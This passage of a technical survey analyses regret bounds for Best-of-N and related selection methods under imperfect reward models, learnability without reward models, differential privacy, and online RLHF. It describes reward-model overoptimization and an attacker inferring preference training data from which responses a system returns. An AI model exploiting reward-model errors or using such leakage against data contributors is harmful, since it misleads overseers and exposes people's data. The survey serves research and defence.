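Increasing b lowers the last term but raises the first. If the reward model is perfect, the first term is zero and ordinary Best-of-N has the smallest bound. If the reward model is badly wrong on a few responses, the tilted error is much smaller at a moderate b than at a large one, so smoothing can give a smaller bound.

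In a numerical example in the paper, the reward model is wrong on 5% of responses, C* and Ĉ are both 20, and N is 256. The bound is lowest at b = 1.9, where it is about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for Best-of-N. But regret can't exceed 1, so neither bound guarantees anything. Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't show which method has lower regret, and the paper's lower bounds don't match its upper ones. The theory can also fit only approximately, because exactly calibrated scores would be uniform between 0 and 1, which would give the top score zero probability and make Ĉ infinite.

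The experiments are better evidence that smoothing helps. Aminian and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and GPT-4o rated how harmless the answers were. Ordinary Best-of-N worked well with a strong reward model, but with a weak one its ratings fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the fall. The differences with the weak model were small, since the plotted ratings span only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Inference-time pessimism performed about as well as soft Best-of-N.

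Calibrating the scores may matter as much as smoothing them. As N grows, soft Best-of-N approaches the KL-regularized policy, whose expected-reward regret was at least 0.18 on the earlier prompt with a rare overvalued response. With calibrated scores and b = 20, the regret on that prompt is about 0.001, because the overvalued response no longer scores far above the good one. Calibration can do harm on the proof prompt. If the reward model correctly scored the two proofs 1 and 0.01, calibration would change the scores to 0.995 and 0.985, and soft Best-of-N with b = 20 would pick the correct proof only about 55% of the time.

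The table lists what each analysis measures and assumes, and which method it shows to be optimal.

| Result | Measure of quality | Error assumption | Coverage assumption | Method shown optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Block and colleagues | Expected true reward | Mean squared error, ε²(x) | C(x) | Inference-time pessimism, up to a constant |
| Sriraman and Block | Win rate against the base policy | Pairwise error, ε_pw(x) | E_M(x) | Best-of-N with a tuned N, up to a logarithm; random choice from the top 1/M, up to a constant |
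| Di and colleagues | True reward of the best of k answers | ε²(x), and the error on the best response | Unique best response with probability 1/C(x) | Best-of-Majority, up to a constant |
| Aminian and colleagues | Expected calibrated reward, which equals win rate | Tilted error, ε_b(x) | Probabilities of the truly best and top-scoring responses | None |

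## What is lost by taking the reward model as given?

The main loss is that developers can rarely check the guarantee. The per-prompt bound depends on ε²(x), the reward model's error on a single prompt. Measuring that error can require true rewards for thousands of responses to the prompt. Theorems that start from labeled data avoid this problem, but they go back to bounding regret averaged over prompts. They also show that an algorithm can sometimes pick good responses reliably without an accurate reward model.

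### How many labels it takes to measure ε²(x)

To estimate ε²(x), a developer could sample responses to x from the base policy, find the true reward of each, and average the squared gaps between r̂ and r*. With rewards from 0 to 1, the hardest case is a reward model that is completely wrong on a few responses and right on the rest. If ε²(x) is 0.01 in that case, only one response in a hundred shows any error, and estimating ε²(x) to within about 10% takes around 10,000 labeled responses. Even if every label agrees with the reward model, the developer needs about 30,000 labels to be 95% confident that ε²(x) is at most 0.0001.

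A developer with enough labels to confirm that the reward model's error on a prompt is small wouldn't need the reward model. Suppose C(x) and C∞(x) are both 16 and the goal is a regret of at most 0.1. Ignoring constants, the per-prompt bound reaches 0.1 when ε²(x) is 0.000625. Confirming an error that small can take 4,800 labels, but a developer who labels just 37 responses and returns the best one has a regret below 0.1.

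The average of ε²(x) over prompts takes far fewer labels to measure. If the average is about 0.01, we can estimate it to within about 10% from one labeled response to each of 10,000 random prompts. Measuring ε²(x) separately on each of those prompts could take 100 million labels.

These figures assume that each label is an exact true reward. Human comparisons carry much less information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, estimating the reward gap between two evenly matched responses to within about 0.1 takes around 400 judgments of the same pair.

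Tasks with checkable answers can supply enough labels to estimate the error. The roughly 20,000 responses per math problem in the experiments of Huang, Block and colleagues are enough to estimate an ε²(x) of 0.01 to within about 7%, once the scores are on the same scale as the rewards. But a new question from a user has no reference answer. If the task comes with a proof checker or a set of program tests, the developer can use that instead of r̂ to select responses. The error is therefore easiest to measure on tasks where r̂ is least needed, though the measurements are still useful for testing the theory.

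### What researchers measure instead

Most evaluations of reward models average over prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy on a single prompt as the share of response pairs that the reward model and the true reward rank the same way. For a set of prompts, accuracy is the mean of these shares.

Other common measures can hide errors on individual prompts even more thoroughly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that correlations over a whole dataset mix a judge's ability to recognize which prompts tend to get good responses with its ability to recognize the better response to a given prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt have true rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. A judge that scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0.96 with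 the true rewards but picks the worse response to each prompt.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) separates the two kinds of error by splitting the mean squared error over a group of responses to one prompt into the squared error of the average score and the variance of the errors around their average. Only the variance affects which response Best-of-N returns. This variance is the sample version of ε²(x) after subtracting the best constant.

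One experiment compared small reward models trained with and without the part of the loss that concerns the average score. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the larger model trained without that part ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the model trained on the full loss. But when each model was used to keep the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the first model's selection had a mean rating 0.118 points lower than the second's, on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model that is better for filtering a dataset can therefore be worse for choosing a response to a single prompt. The data contain only four rated responses per prompt, so these results describe the models' average behavior and give little information about ε²(x) on any one prompt.

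Without labels, one can measure only how the reward model's scores are distributed. *InfAlign* (2024) took ten prompts with 100 responses each and compared each response's score with its rank among the responses to that prompt. The relationship between score and rank varied considerably across prompts, so a score of 0.8 may be exceptional on one prompt and ordinary on another, but this comparison doesn't show whether either score is correct.

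A reward model can also predict its own error. The models in *RewardUQ* (2026) give upper and lower confidence bounds on the reward of each response. If the bounds were always right, a developer could average the squared distance between them over sampled responses and get an upper limit on ε²(x) without any labels. But a check against held-out data can only show that the bounds are right on average, and they may be wrong for many responses to the same unusual prompt.

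*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly predicts an interval for each response and gives responses with wide intervals less weight in training. The paper states that its construction achieves conditional coverage, meaning reliability on each input. Given the impossibility results for conformal prediction, that claim needs further assumptions, such as the model's estimated quantiles being accurate everywhere.

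*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set N, the number of responses, for each prompt. It predicts a lower bound on p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and draws enough responses to make at least one success likely. If the bound is 0.1, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 draws. If the lower bound holds 90% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%. Although N is set for each prompt, the 86% is an average over prompts, because the proof requires new prompts to be exchangeable with those in a validation set.

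### Learning to choose without a reward model

Hanneke and colleagues ask when a learner can pick good responses from a batch without being given a reward model. The learner trains on n prompts drawn independently from ρ, each with N responses from the base policy, and every response is labeled good or bad. It then receives a new prompt with N unlabeled responses. The learner knows a class R of reward functions that contains r*.

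They also assume that the base policy gives a good response with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. C(x) is then at most 1/γ for a comparator that gives only the base policy's good responses.

They call R alignment learnable if some algorithm can achieve any error rate η with finite sampling and data. For any γ, η and δ, there must be a finite batch size such that, for every N at least that large, some finite n keeps the learner's error rate on new prompts at or below η with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data. The required N and n can't depend on r*, ρ or the base policy, since the learner doesn't know them.

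By the main theorem, R is alignment learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. To define this dimension, take d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. There are 2^d ways to choose which response in each pair is good and which is bad. R shatters the pairs if it contains a reward function for every one of these choices. The alignment dimension is the largest number of pairs that R can shatter, and it is infinite if there is no largest number.

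The definition ignores pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad, because the choice between them doesn't matter. This makes the condition weaker than being able to learn the reward function, as the paper's examples show.

### Three examples in which standard methods fail

In the first example, every prompt has the same two possible responses, A and B. A is always good, and B is good on an arbitrary set of prompts. Whether B is good on a new prompt cannot be determined from any finite dataset, so the reward function is impossible to learn. But the learner can pick a good response without any data, so the alignment dimension is 0. It returns A if A is in the batch and otherwise returns B, which must be good if the batch contains any good response.

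Fitting a reward function to the labels can fail here. Suppose B is always bad. A function that rates B as good on every unseen prompt still fits the training data perfectly. It scores A and B equally, so Best-of-N may return B every time, depending on how it breaks ties. The earlier bound for the whole process, from preference data to response, gives no guarantee because it contains log|F|, which is infinite for this class.

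In the second example, each prompt has 101 numbered responses. Those up to some cutoff are good, and the cutoff varies freely between prompts. The alignment dimension is again 0, because a lower-numbered response is never worse than a higher-numbered one. Suppose the cutoff is random and the base policy gives only the last good response and the first bad one, each half the time. A binary reward function fixed before the prompt arrives can't locate the cutoff. When the batch contains both responses, Best-of-N with random tie-breaking picks the good one at most 50.5% of the time.

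Pessimism works on this second example. Here it means accepting a response only if it is good under every reward function that fits the training data and makes at least one candidate good. The lowest-numbered candidate always passes this test.

Pessimism fails on the third example, which is the same as the first except that A and B swap roles on one unknown prompt. On any prompt missing from the training data, A might be the only good response, or B might be, so pessimism accepts neither. The alignment dimension is 1, and a simple rule that chooses A unless the training data show that this is the exceptional prompt works. If the exceptional prompt is common enough for this rule to err on more than 1% of new prompts and their batches, 300 training prompts would reveal it at least 95% of the time.

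The simple rule succeeds because the guarantee is averaged over prompts, so a wrong choice on one rare prompt is an acceptable risk, whereas pessimism requires certainty on every prompt.

A reward model with real-valued scores can still work in all three examples. In the second, scoring response number j as 1 − j/101 lets Best-of-N pick correctly every time the batch contains a good response. Its ε²(x) is at least 0.245 on every prompt, so √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is at least 0.70 against a comparator that always gives the good response. The per-prompt bound is therefore nearly useless here, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly and so has zero pairwise error, the measure Sriraman and Block use. The other two examples also have suitable scoring rules that can be chosen before the new prompt arrives. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued reward function in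 advance is enough for every learnable class.

### The pairwise tournament

The algorithm that works for every class with a finite alignment dimension learns to compare responses instead of scoring them:

1. For each training prompt, pick two of the labeled responses at random. Keep the pair if exactly one of them is good.
2. Use these pairs to train a comparator that predicts which of two responses is better.
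3. For a new prompt, compare every pair of candidates and return the one with the most wins.

The comparator only has to be right about pairs with one good and one bad response. Suppose a batch has 4 good and 7 bad responses. Each good response beats all 7 bad ones, so it has at least 7 wins. Each bad response can beat at most the other 6 bad ones. The response with the most wins is therefore good, however the comparator judges the remaining pairs.

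A batch of (1/γ) log(2/η) candidates is large enough to contain a good response with probability at least 1 − η/2. For an alignment dimension of d, the number of training prompts that the theorem requires is then, up to constants and logarithms,

n = (N²/η) × (d + log(1/δ))

The factor N² appears because the comparator must be right on up to N(N − 1)/2 pairs at once. For γ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, a batch of 11 is enough, and with d = 10 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 160,000 prompts. For γ = 0.01, the batch grows to 530 and the formula gives about 365 million prompts. At that size, the tournament takes about 140,000 comparisons per prompt, while Best-of-N needs 530 scores.

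To show that a finite dimension is necessary, Hanneke and colleagues construct a prompt distribution over d shattered pairs. The n training batches can reveal the better response in at most nN of these pairs. If d is at least 4nN², most new batches contain only responses from pairs the learner has never seen, so it can only guess. With probability at least 2/7 over the training data, its error rate is then at least 1/8. This proves that no finite dataset is enough when the dimension is infinite. However, the amounts of data in the lower and upper bounds differ by a factor of order N⁴, even for a fixed error rate, and the best possible amount is unknown.

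### Learning from correct answers alone

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that never sees a bad response. Each training prompt is drawn independently from ρ and comes with one correct answer from a demonstrator, who may choose among correct answers in any way. The learner must answer a new prompt, and any correct answer is acceptable. The true reward belongs to a known finite class R.

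Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting no matter how much data there is. For example, suppose there is one prompt and R contains two reward functions. The true one accepts 101 answers and the false one accepts 100. They share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. Suppose also that each function's candidate policy chooses uniformly among the answers that function accepts. The false function's policy then gives each demonstration a probability of 1/100, while the true function's policy gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false function's policy, which is correct 1% of the time.

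The algorithm that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every reward function in R instead of committing to one function. Each weight starts at 1, and the algorithm returns the answer whose accepting functions have the largest total weight. In the example, this is the answer that both functions accept. After each demonstration, the algorithm removes every function that rejects the demonstrated answer and doubles the weight of each remaining function that rejects the algorithm's own answer.

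The algorithm chooses the answer with the most weight, so the functions that accept the demonstrated answer but not the algorithm's can't outweigh those that accept the algorithm's answer but not the demonstrated one. The first group gains weight and the second loses it, so the total weight never increases. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true function, which can't exceed the initial total of |R|. The algorithm therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 20 for about a million functions.

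To get a guarantee for new prompts, the learner goes through the n demonstrations once and then answers each new prompt with the weights from a randomly chosen step. With probability at least 1 − δ,

averaged regret ≤ (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/n

For a million functions and δ = 0.05, an error rate of 0.01 takes about 27,000 demonstrations. If the demonstrator falls short of the best possible reward by Δ on average, the bound gains a term of order √(Δ log|R|/n). For a reward network with a billion 32-bit parameters, log|R| can be 22 billion, and the same error rate would take about 35 trillion demonstrations by the bound. The algorithm also has to search over all possible answers and keep a weight for every function, which is impossible for a network of that size.

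Hanneke and colleagues name the restriction to finite classes as a main limitation of this earlier work. Their theorem covers infinite classes, but the learner needs labels for both good and bad responses, and a base policy that gives good responses often enough. Joshi and colleagues point out that a learner cannot recover the reward function from demonstrations alone, but in both papers the learner can succeed without identifying r*. Theories that first bound ε²(x) and then analyze selection can therefore require more than the task does.

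### How the training data can leak

A fixed reward model still contains information about the people whose preferences trained it. Jain and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to know whether the training data include a particular comparison. The attacker sends prompts likely to produce responses similar to the two in that comparison and watches which ones the system returns. Because Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring candidate, a small change in the scores can noticeably change how often each response appears.

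The standard protection is differential privacy. An algorithm has a privacy budget of ε_priv if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of exp(ε_priv). Smaller budgets give stronger protection. The amount of noise an algorithm must add depends on Δ_r, the most that one person's data can change any score.

Their first algorithm, PrivBoN, adds random noise with a Gumbel distribution of scale σ = 2Δ_r/ε_priv to every score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. This is equivalent to soft Best-of-N with b = 1/σ, and as N grows it approaches the KL-regularized policy with β = σ. For large enough N, and up to constants,

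per-prompt regret ≤ σ C(x) + ε²(x)/σ + √(C(x)·ε²(x))

The best σ is ε(x)/√C(x), which gives a regret of the same order as the limit for any algorithm. If privacy requires no more noise than this, Jain and colleagues call it free. The condition is

ε_priv ≥ 2Δ_r √C(x)/ε(x)

In their example, ε(x) = 0.35, Δ_r = 0.1 and C(x) = 2, so any privacy budget above about 0.8 is free. But the threshold rises as the reward model improves. With ε(x) = 0.01, C(x) = 16 and the same Δ_r, the threshold is 80, and a guarantee with a factor of e^80 offers no meaningful protection. Meaningful privacy is therefore free here only when the reward model is inaccurate enough to need the noise anyway. Checking the condition also requires knowing C(x) and ε(x).

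The theorem assumes that the reward model's errors are Gaussian, which makes large errors very rare. Jain and colleagues say their qualitative conclusions hold without this assumption. But the KL-regularized policy can then fail to match the limit, as it did on the earlier prompt with a rare overvalued response.

Their second algorithm, PrivITP, is a private version of inference-time pessimism. It adds Gaussian noise to the threshold λ, then draws new responses and adds Gaussian noise to their scores before rejection sampling. With the best β and enough draws, its regret is at most of order

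√(C(x) × (ε²(x) + R_max σ))

where σ is now the total noise. This doesn't require Gaussian errors, but even a little noise is expensive when the reward model is accurate. With C(x) = 16, ε(x) = 0.01 and R_max = 1, noise of 0.01 raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.40. Keeping the noise term no larger than ε²(x) would require a σ of at most 0.0001. For the threshold step alone, with a budget of 1 and a failure probability of 10^−5, one person's data could then change a score by at most about 0.00002.

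The experiments used the same tasks and reward models as Huang, Block and colleagues. With Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, OASST as the reward model and 4,096 draws, Best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.2%, while PrivBoN raised it by 0.3% and PrivITP by 0.8%. Ordinary pessimism raised it by 0.9%, so the noise reduced accuracy only slightly in this case.

Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with the earlier paper. With LLAMA-RM on MMLU, Jain and colleagues found that Best-of-N lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 12.7%, whereas Huang, Block and colleagues found a 25.4% improvement with twice as many draws. Differences in prompting or grading may explain this, and they could matter more than the choice of algorithm.

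Privacy also connects prompts that the per-prompt theory treats separately. Every response reveals a little about the training data, so a system that answers many prompts uses up its total privacy budget. PrivITP uses less of the budget per response by counting only the candidates it examines before accepting one, which are often far fewer than N. In a test on GSM8K, this let it answer about three times as many questions as worst-case accounting would allow. The total budget in that test was 50, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

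### Why the assumption is still useful

A developer who uses somebody else's reward model may have no labeled responses to the prompts that users will send. The learning theorems require labels or demonstrations from the same prompt distribution, so they don't apply to this developer. Sometimes there is no preference dataset to analyze. Huang, Block and colleagues note that r̂ can come from the base policy itself, for instance when a language model judges its own responses.

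Some of the earlier conclusions hold even if nobody can measure ε²(x). For example, pessimism's regret bound doesn't grow with N, and a different selection method can sometimes improve on Best-of-N with the same reward model.

Fixing the reward model also separates the effect of selection from the effect of better scores. In the GSM8K experiments of Huang, Block and colleagues with Phi-3-Mini, switching from Best-of-N to pessimism changed the improvement over the base policy by at most 6.5 percentage points for any one reward model. Replacing the OASST reward model with ARMO-RM changed that improvement by about 19 points for Best-of-N and 12 for pessimism. On that task, a better reward model would have helped a developer more than a better way of selecting responses.

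## What changes when prompts arrive one after another and feedback comes back?

A deployed system can learn from reactions to its responses, so its reward model can improve as prompts come in. Theorists then bound the regret summed over all rounds. A very simple algorithm can keep this sum roughly logarithmic in the number of rounds if every prompt comes from the same distribution, but it can fail in every round if prompts can come in any order. A guarantee for arbitrary orders requires either a more restricted class of reward functions or a stronger way of fitting them.

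### Regret summed over rounds

In round t, a prompt x_t arrives and the current policy π_t responds. The learner then receives a noisy measurement of the response's true reward, or a judge's choice between two responses, and uses it to refit r̂ and update the policy. Cumulative regret is the sum, over T rounds, of the regret of π_t on x_t. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

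With a fixed reward model, the order of the prompts doesn't matter, because the algorithm carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. A learner uses feedback from earlier prompts to respond to later ones, so it matters whether they are similar. When prompts are independent draws from ρ, the expected regret in each round is the averaged regret of the current policy. When prompts are arbitrary, x_t could even be chosen by someone who has studied all the previous responses. There is no ρ to average over in that case, so a bound has to hold for the prompts that actually arrive.

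Most of the recent theory, like some of the offline theory, measures regret against the best KL-penalized policy. This penalized regret can be zero even when the true reward is far below the best possible. Suppose the base policy gives the only correct response 1% of the time, and β = 0.2. The best penalized policy gives that response 60% of the time, so a learner with no penalized regret still loses 0.4 in true reward every round.

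### How long a class of functions can keep surprising the learner

A prompt is surprising if two candidate reward functions agree on all the data so far but disagree about a response to it. The eluder dimension measures how much surprise a class of functions allows. For a new prompt x and response y, let

U²(x, y) = the largest value, over pairs of candidates f and g, of (f(x, y) − g(x, y))² / (λ + sum over past rounds of (f(x_i, y_i) − g(x_i, y_i))²)

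where λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension d_E is the largest possible sum of min(1, U²) over T rounds, where the maximum is over every sequence of prompts and responses. It therefore describes the worst order in which the prompts could arrive. If reward is linear in d features, d_E is of order d log T, because after the data have covered every direction in the feature space, little can surprise the learner.

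Other classes have a much larger eluder dimension. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has two possible responses, A, which earns 1, and B, which earns 0. The class contains the true reward function and 1,000 faulty ones, each of which swaps the two rewards on a different prompt and is right on all the others. When a prompt first arrives, the function that is wrong on it has matched the true rewards on all the earlier data. Each new prompt therefore adds 1 to the sum, and over 1,000 rounds d_E is 1,000, while the logarithm of the number of candidates is only 6.9.

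### A logarithmic bound that uses the eluder dimension

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an optimistic algorithm. In each round it fits r̂ to the past rewards by least squares and adds a bonus to the score of every response. The bonus is proportional to U(x, y), up to a maximum of 1, so it is large where the data leave the reward uncertain. It then responds with the KL-regularized policy for these raised scores. If the true reward function is one of M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

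cumulative penalized regret ≤ constant × (1/β) × d_E × log(MT/δ)

Earlier analyses of this problem gave regret bounds of order √T. They dropped the KL terms partway through the proof and ended with a sum of bonuses. Zhao and colleagues keep those terms and get a sum of squared bonuses instead. If the bonuses shrink like 1/√t, they add up to about 200 over 10,000 rounds, while their squares add up to about 10.

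The proof hardly uses the theorem's assumption that prompts come from one distribution. The least-squares step requires only that the noise in each reward has mean zero given everything that came before. With high probability, the bonus is then at least as large as the error of r̂ on every prompt and response simultaneously. The algebra that turns errors into regret works on one prompt at a time, and the eluder dimension already covers the worst-case sequence. The same argument therefore bounds the expected total regret on whatever prompts arrive, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the earlier exchanges. A high-probability bound needs an extra term for the randomness in the sampled responses. The true reward function must still be fixed and belong to the class.

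The proof also contains a per-prompt bound. In any round, the penalized regret on x is at most 4/β times the average squared bonus over the policy's responses to x. With β = 1 and a bonus of 0.1 on every response, the bound is 0.04. The learner could in principle compute this bound before responding because, unlike a bound in terms of ε²(x), it doesn't require true rewards for new responses to x. In practice, finding U for a neural network means searching over all pairs of networks. The bound is also not useful for a prompt that shares no structure with the data, because the bonus there is 1.

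### Greedy sampling without the eluder dimension

A greedy algorithm leaves out the bonus. It uses the KL-regularized policy for r̂ itself, so it still responds at random but does nothing extra to explore. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that this also has logarithmic regret, with a bound that still contains the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove that dependence. For M candidate functions with values between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

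cumulative penalized regret ≤ constant × (1/β) × e^(2/β) × log T × log(MT/δ)

The proof has three steps:

1. The penalized regret in round t, averaged over ρ, is at most S_t/β. Here S_t is the mean squared error of r̂ on prompts from ρ and responses from a policy "between" the learner's and the optimal one, meaning the policy that a mixture of r̂ and r* would produce.
2. Least squares guarantees that the current r̂ would have done well in the past. Its mean squared errors on prompts from ρ and responses from each earlier policy add up to at most 72 log(2MT³/δ). All these policies reweight the same base policy by a bounded exponential, so none gives any response more than e^(2/β) times as often as another. S_t is therefore at most e^(2/β) times the error under any one earlier policy, and hence at most e^(2/β) times the average over the t − 1 past rounds. This makes it of order e^(2/β) log(MT/δ)/t.
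3. Adding 1/t over all rounds gives log T.

The second step needs a common prompt distribution because it compares the error on the current prompt, x_t, with the errors in past rounds. The factor e^(2/β) corrects only for differences in how the policies respond to the same prompt, not for changes in the prompts. If x_t is unlike any earlier prompt, r̂ may be wrong on x_t even if it was accurate in every past round.

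The class with 1,000 faulty functions shows how much the order of prompts matters. Suppose the feedback has no noise, and when several candidates fit the data equally well, the learner chooses the lowest-numbered faulty one. If prompts are uniform random draws, the fitted function is wrong on only one prompt in a thousand, and the learner makes about 7.5 mistakes on average before it has ruled out every faulty function. If the prompts instead arrive in numerical order, the learner is wrong in each of the first 1,000 rounds. With β = 1 and a base policy that gives A and B equally often, each mistake adds 0.46 to the penalized regret, so the total is about 462 in numerical order and averages about 3.5 with random draws. In larger versions of the example, the total in numerical order grows in proportion to the number of candidates, while the greedy bound grows only with powers of the logarithm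 of that number, so the theorem is false for prompts in arbitrary order.

This order is especially harmful because of the learner's rule for ties, but a random rule isn't safe either. If the learner chooses at random among the functions that fit, someone who can inspect its choice can keep sending whichever prompt it gets wrong and eventually cause all 1,000 mistakes.

### The price of relying on the base policy to explore

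Greedy sampling explores only because the KL penalty keeps it close to a random base policy. As β falls, the policy concentrates on whatever r̂ currently favors, and the factor e^(2/β) grows very quickly. The optimistic bound has d_E where the greedy bound has e^(2/β) log T. Ignoring constants, the table shows how large the eluder dimension must be for the greedy bound to be smaller over 10,000 rounds:

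| β | e^(2/β) | Greedy bound is smaller if d_E exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 503 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 203,000 |

The eluder dimension can't exceed the number of rounds, so at β = 0.2 the greedy bound is never the smaller of the two here. The explicit constants are also large. Always using the base policy gives a penalized regret of at most 1 per round. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the greedy bound guarantees an average below 1 only after about 420,000 rounds at β = 1, and after about 17 billion at β = 0.2.

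Wang and colleagues ran both algorithms for 5,000 rounds on a problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate functions. Greedy sampling had lower regret than the optimistic algorithm under strong and moderate regularization, but higher regret when regularization was very weak. This matches the direction of the theory, though we can't conclude much about language models from such a small problem. The theorem also extends to preference feedback, with the same factor under the Bradley–Terry model and a factor of e^(3/β) when preferences need not come from a reward.

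Greedy algorithms can avoid the exponential factor in some settings. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a bound of order (1/β) d⁴ (log T)²/C_min for preferences that depend on d features of each response. With 100 features, the factor d⁴ is 100 million. The bound holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL. It assumes that the available responses cover every feature direction, to a degree measured by C_min, and that prompts come from a single distribution.

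### Bounded regret for the top response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, runs the same kind of greedy algorithm but scores only the response that r̂ ranks first. The resulting "temperature-zero regret" is the true reward of the best response minus that of r̂'s top choice, averaged over prompts from ρ. Under a margin condition, its expected total stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of rounds.

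The margin condition requires almost every prompt to have a unique best response, with a reward at least some fixed Δ higher than that of any other response the base policy can give. Many ordinary prompts don't meet this condition. "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equally good answers to the same question, and a request for a poem may have thousands of answers of nearly equal quality. Kang defends the condition by arguing that people can't reliably tell apart responses whose rewards differ very little. That is a reason to ignore such differences when measuring regret, but it doesn't imply that they don't occur.

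The condition must also hold for every candidate reward function, which is very restrictive. If one can move gradually from any candidate to any other without leaving the class, as in a neural network whose weights vary continuously, then every function along the way has a top response with a lead of at least Δ. A small enough change in the function can't overturn that lead, so all the candidates agree on the top response to almost every prompt and there is nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes that split into separate clusters, such as a finite list of functions.

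Those classes allow only finitely many rules for choosing a top response, so averaged regret is either zero or at least some positive amount. The chance that the fitted function still gives a wrong rule falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the sum of these chances is finite and the bound is constant. Because this kind of regret can't be negative, an average of zero also guarantees that the top response is right on every prompt with positive probability. Reaching zero can take a long time if two candidates differ only on a rare prompt.

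The constant can also be enormous. For pairwise comparisons, it grows like e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centering. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 2 × 10^17 at β = 0.2. The regret also excludes the random responses that the algorithm gives while collecting feedback, which are the ones users see.

In the simulation, regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. The test problem had six responses and 20,000 prompts, and Kang searched through 47 randomly generated problems to find one whose best response always led by at least 0.2. The true reward function therefore satisfied the margin condition, but the fitted class did not. That class consisted of all 5 × 5 matrices with entries between 0 and 1, and Kang notes that it includes the zero matrix, under which all responses tie. Removing that matrix wouldn't help, because moving gradually between the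 remaining matrices can still produce ties. The fast learning occurred outside the theorem's assumptions, and a weaker condition may be enough to explain it.

### Two regression guarantees from bandit theory

Research on contextual bandits had already worked out what arbitrary prompts cost when there is no KL penalty. There, a "context" plays the role of the prompt and an "action" that of the response. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, let an adversary choose every context after seeing the history. Their algorithm, SquareCB, predicts the reward of each of K actions and gives most of the probability to the one with the highest prediction. Every other action gets probability

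1/(K + γ × predicted shortfall)

where γ controls how greedy the algorithm is. With three actions, γ = 100 and predicted shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.5, the probabilities are 90.4%, 7.7% and 1.9%.

SquareCB needs an online regression method that predicts each reward before seeing it. For every possible sequence, the method's total squared error must be at most Reg(T) more than that of the best candidate function. SquareCB's cumulative regret is then of order √(K T Reg(T)) with high probability. For a finite class F, some method achieves Reg(T) ≤ 2 log|F|, regardless of the eluder dimension. Foster and Rakhlin point out that optimistic algorithms can have regret proportional to |F| when the class has no helpful structure.

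Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Their algorithm, FALCON, needs only an offline regression method, which takes a batch of independent examples and returns a function with a small expected squared error on new draws from the same distribution. This is ordinary supervised learning, and efficient methods exist for many more function classes than in online regression. FALCON also refits rarely, with about 20 fits in a million rounds if the time between fits doubles each time.

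For a finite class, both algorithms have regret of order √(K T log|F|). Allowing an arbitrary order therefore requires a stronger regression guarantee but doesn't worsen the rate. In the example with 1,000 prompts, every faulty function has an expected squared error of 0.001 under uniform draws, so an offline method may return any of them. An online method can't select one faulty function after another, but it could average the predictions of all the functions that still fit the data. That average favors A on each new prompt, whatever the order, except for a possible tie on the last one.

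Recent work on arbitrary contexts still relies on the stronger guarantee. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), which covers problems with costs as well as rewards, assumes an online regression method. It gives examples of such methods with guarantees for finite and linear classes, and suggests a neural network trained by online gradient descent for practical use.

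The factor K makes both classical bounds useless for language models, which can give an astronomical number of responses. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) replaces K with 1/h by comparing the algorithm only with policies that never choose an action more than 1/h times as often as a base distribution does. This caps uniform coverage, C∞(x), with the base distribution in place of the base policy. Regret is then of order √(T log|F|/h), and an offline regression method is enough to achieve it.

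Qin and Zhang also begin by proving a bound for each context on the regret summed over rounds. Like the per-prompt bounds with a given reward model, it contains the squared error of the fitted functions on that context. They use independence when they average over contexts, because offline regression controls only the average error. They suggest that this per-context bound could help guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient, but that would require knowing the error for each patient.

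Their approach also allows the context distribution to change somewhat between rounds. If the probability ratio between each round's distribution and a fixed base distribution is at most A, the regret bound grows by a factor of A^(3/2), which is 8 for A = 4. As before, the bound gives no guarantee for prompts that the base distribution never produces.
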